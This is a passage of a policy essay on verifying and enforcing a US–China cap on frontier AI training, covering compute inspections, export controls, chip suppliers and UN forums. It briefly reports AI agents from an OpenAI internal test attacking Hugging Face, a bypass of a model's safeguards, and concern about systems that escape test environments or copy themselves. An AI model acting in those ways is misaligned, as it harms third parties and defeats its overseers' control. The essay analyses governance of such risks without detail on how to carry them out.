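Notification needs little inspection, and existing methods are good enough for it. Data centre inspections would do almost nothing to detect breaches of a shared norm about human control of weapons, because chip records cannot show whether an officer would make the final decision in a war.

If inspectors had full access, the two powers could probably introduce a rough verified limit now. They could ban runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, register their chips, put many of them in isolated pods, and use satellites and intelligence agencies to look for large hidden sites. Baker and colleagues' technical layers are not ready, so inspectors would need more physical access than either government has shown signs of granting.

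Such a limit might also do too little. Judging by Kimi K2 Thinking, developers could stay far below the cap and still build models near the 2025 frontier. Present methods cannot confidently verify compliance with a cap low enough to prevent this. Joint enforcement would be weaker still, except perhaps against a third state that depended on imported chips.

A joint trial could change this assessment. Each government would offer a data centre with about 10,000 chips for six months, fitted with taps and meters designed by engineers from both countries. The operators would try to hide training runs that used 10 per cent of the chips' time. The inspectors would try to find those runs and to extract a dummy model planted on the site. If they found nearly every run and never extracted the model, the case for a verified limit would be much stronger. Hidden sites would need a separate test, in which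 a government concealed several clusters of 1,000 chips on its own territory and an ally's intelligence service tried to find them.

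## Whether the powers could bring firms and other states with them

The United States and China could agree on a training cap and on ways to check it, and still be unable to put it into effect. Companies run the training and own most of the chips in both countries. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea control steps in making new chips. Most other countries would eventually have to accept the cap too.

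### Washington's powers over its developers

At the end of 2026, no US federal law required a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the order rules out using this part to create mandatory licences.

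Ten days later the government forced two models off the market anyway. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

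The legal basis for the order was shaky. The department can tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and it has often done so to block chip sales to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer abroad who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model's weights or code. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. However, engineers can also reverse-engineer source code from a finished program, and giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

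The episode suggests that Washington can cut off a model's users quickly, at least when the company complies before contesting the order. It is much weaker evidence that Washington could stop a training run conducted by American staff in the United States. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, and an export order would probably only have kept foreign employees away from that test.

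The White House accord of 29 September does not fill this gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee it all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover its agents' attack in less than a week. But the auditors report to the board,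 and none of the four promises requires a company to tell the government anything.

The FRONTIER Act is one of several bills that would go further. It would make developers report incidents and let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

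The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the bill covers only systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes, so it might well not have covered that attack.

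Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump prefers to let firms police themselves and could veto any of these bills. A president who wanted incident reports could perhaps require them without Congress. In 2023 Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report very large training runs.

Companies can also change what their government wants. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months. A training cap would cost the largest American companies far more than a single chip rule, so they would presumably lobby harder.

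### Beijing's powers over its developers

China has binding rules, but they mostly govern what AI services tell the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers must assess and file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and must keep it from producing banned content (ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026)). By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services, and local offices had registered 955 applications built on models already filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The measures exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a model far above a joint cap without having to file anything until it launched a product.

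A newer draft applies more directly to frontier AI. On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, companies would need a licence to export a model with at least two trillion parameters, one trained on at least 10²⁶ FLOP, or one in the top ten of a leaderboard. They could not export systems that are very good at hacking, escaping test environments or copying themselves. Running a covered model abroad would also count as exporting it, whereas American law leaves that question open (The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026)).

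Exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A joint cap would require Beijing to know which models have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Beijing could learn this from the registrations, but only for models that a company wants to send abroad.

Chinese officials have often intervened without such precise rules. In November 2020 they halted a share sale worth more than $34 billion by the financial company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. They could probably stop a named laboratory's training run within a day, but they would have to know about it, and a company that expected punishment might hide an accident from them. Informal power is also hard for a rival to check, because a telephone call from a ministry leaves no judge's order or published licence for American officials to examine.

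| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about an incident quickly | State laws and voluntary reports | Frameworks call for rapid reports |
| Cut off foreign users | Done once, on doubtful legal grounds | Probably possible; the draft would make the power clearer |
| Stop an internal test or training run | No clear power without a new law | No specific rule, but a company would be unlikely to refuse |

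Either government could take on a duty to report with fairly modest new rules. A duty to stop would be harder for Washington. If Beijing asked it to halt a dangerous run within six hours, a company might agree, but a president's promise to China would not by itself give him the power to compel one that refused. Beijing would instead have trouble proving that it had kept its promise.

### What chip suppliers would have to do

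A joint cap would depend on records from the companies that make chips and chipmaking tools. TSMC in Taiwan would have to report how many AI chips it made and who received them. ASML in the Netherlands would have to account for its lithography machines. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used in AI chips, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment, so their sales records could provide a second count. If memory makers had shipped enough memory for 500,000 chips and chipmakers declared 400,000, inspectors could ask about the other 100,000. Suppliers would also have to refuse sales to anyone who broke the rules.

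The United States is already finding out how its allies react to such orders. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and others 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, Washington could extend its own law to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of ASML machines already in China (IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026)). More than 300 operate there, and without maintenance Chinese factories would start producing more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months (IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026)).

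The Netherlands, a close American ally, shares much of the bill's purpose, but its government called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable". The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said he too wants to keep sensitive technology from going where it could harm Dutch security, but that countries must do this voluntarily (The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*).

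ASML also faces pressure from China, which has threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. A joint regime would end that conflict, since both powers would be asking for the same thing. But the Dutch could then no longer turn to one power for help against the other.

The suppliers would have considerable bargaining power, because no other company makes machines comparable to ASML's most advanced ones and a replacement for TSMC would take many years to build. They could ask to be compensated for lost revenue. ASML's finance chief said that a full servicing ban in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, or about €4.7 billion a year at 2025 levels, which two great powers could afford to cover. The Dutch would probably also want a vote on limits that applied to their own industry. Japan and South Korea might ask for guaranteed access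 to chips and frontier models, since both have AI developers of their own.

Taiwan's position is much harder. It would have to send production records to a body half run by China, which claims the island. It might also fear that a cap on chip production would give other countries less reason to defend it. It would probably first ask for American security assurances, which China would oppose. China would also not let it take part as a state.

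### The objection to rule by a few

Most countries have neither a frontier AI laboratory nor a chip industry. Even a sensible cap set by the United States and China would conflict with sovereign equality, because it would bind those other countries without their agreement.

Other states could also object to the cap's effect on them. Many developing countries depend on AI systems that they "cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt", according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), which summarises a UN report. A cap would ask these countries to promise never to build a frontier model, in exchange for a similar promise from two countries that already have many. A vote would not make that exchange equal, and access to American models would still leave these countries without a say in decisions.

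### The UN's panel and dialogue

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies meant to serve every country. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts from all regions and published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The panel's central warning is that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Its first full assessment is due in 2027 (Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*).

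The panel cannot regulate anyone, but its evidence could bring the two great powers' estimates of the danger closer together if both trusted it. That would matter because, in the earlier payoff example, one government with a low estimate could be enough to start a race. Trust in the panel will be hard to earn. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel needs independence from governments as well as political legitimacy among them.

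The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political forum. It brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, and more than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa (Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

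The main result of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance so far is a summary published in September, in which the chairs admit that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the chairs of that meeting, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must seek agreement on "common understandings" before a UN review that September. The centre's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed that the first two meetings go further and produce a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and another for access to AI.

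The Dialogue gives small states a voice, but so far only in discussions that bind nobody. It has perhaps been more useful for showing what governments want. In the consultations, governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first (Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue* (2026)).

### Several overlapping institutions

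If neither two powers nor the whole UN can govern AI alone, several institutions could divide the work. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, a scientific panel, funds and smaller clubs of states.

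Klein and Patrick want the institutions to build scientific understanding, set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. Membership could vary by task. Every country might belong to the scientific body, while a few capable states handled a security problem that required speed. Governments could also start with informal agreements instead of waiting for a treaty.

They admit that such a system can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that governments can choose the forum they like best or create a rival one. Events since 2024 fit both the prediction and the warning. The UN has its panel and Dialogue, Washington and Beijing have their own talks, and China has founded WAICO. After the summer's meetings, Brookings (2026) said the UN forum was advancing while China sought to build an alternative.

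This is partly compatible with joint government. The United States and China could limit their own training as one part of the complex, without other countries having to accept them as rulers of everything else. The arrangement would suit mutual restraint quite well, but it would be much weaker against a third country that wanted to exceed the limit, because that country could stay out of the institution that set it.

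### What a closed club cannot withhold

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an AI regime could similarly offer access to frontier models in return for restraint. Open-weight models make that offer less valuable, because the best of them trail the leading closed models by only months.

Running a large model takes little hardware by a government's standards. Kimi K3 has at least two trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, which cost about $750,000 in total. Compressed to half a byte each, they would fit on 13 chips, fewer than the 16 at which the draft treaty would require registration. These figures leave out working memory, so a real system would need somewhat more. A ministry in almost any country could afford one, though serving millions of people would take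 thousands of chips.

A club could therefore withhold the newest models and large amounts of computing power, but not the models that its members' companies had already published, though it could try to stop further publication. China's draft would exempt open-source technology that is already public and make licences for other open-source exports automatic. Colville thinks it is still unclear whether this amounts to extra paperwork or a new means of control. American action has been narrower. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that a bill introduced in October would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices. The bill would not restrict their use in other countries, such as Indonesia or Nigeria.

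Stopping the publication of open weights would also anger the countries that the regime needed to persuade, because for many of them, open-weight models are the only advanced AI that a foreign government cannot switch off.

### What other states would want in return

Defenders of a directorate reply that lesser states accept unequal rules when the rules make them safer or give them something they want. Nuclear non-proliferation and Resolution 1540 both support this claim. But safety is a weak incentive to join. If a cap prevented a disaster, Brazil would be safer whether or not it had signed, so it has reason to welcome the cap but not necessarily to accept inspectors. Access to the technology works better as an incentive because the powers can reserve it for members.

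Access through American or Chinese online services would probably not be enough. In June 2026, every foreign customer lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours because of a dispute between one company and its government. Access could also deepen dependence. McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the UN's own plans to spread AI rely on private investment that could leave poorer countries tied to the same few companies.

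Giving countries their own chips would solve that problem, but they could use the chips to break the cap they were being rewarded for accepting. Suppose the powers gave 2 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to 100 countries. Each would get about 4,000. If these performed like H100s, any one of the countries could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 weeks.

The isolated pods proposed for verification could help. A pod of 128 H100s could hold four or five copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, but would be far too slow for a banned training run. The powers could place pods in each member country, under local ownership, and let inspectors check only the cables. Members would have AI that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily turn off. Members would also need trained staff and the right to test the models themselves. Otherwise, they would still depend on systems they could not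 inspect.

The bargain would need political terms too. The powers would have to accept the same inspections as everyone else and warn any country that an escaped agent might reach. Other members should be able to block changes to their own obligations, which the draft treaty would not allow. The Dutch case suggests that even a rich country that already has access and would gain safety will insist on this.

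The limits should also expire unless members renew them. In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons lost their best means of pressing the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to disarm. A renewal vote every five years would let weaker states credibly threaten to let the limits lapse, though Washington and Beijing would probably resist it for that reason.
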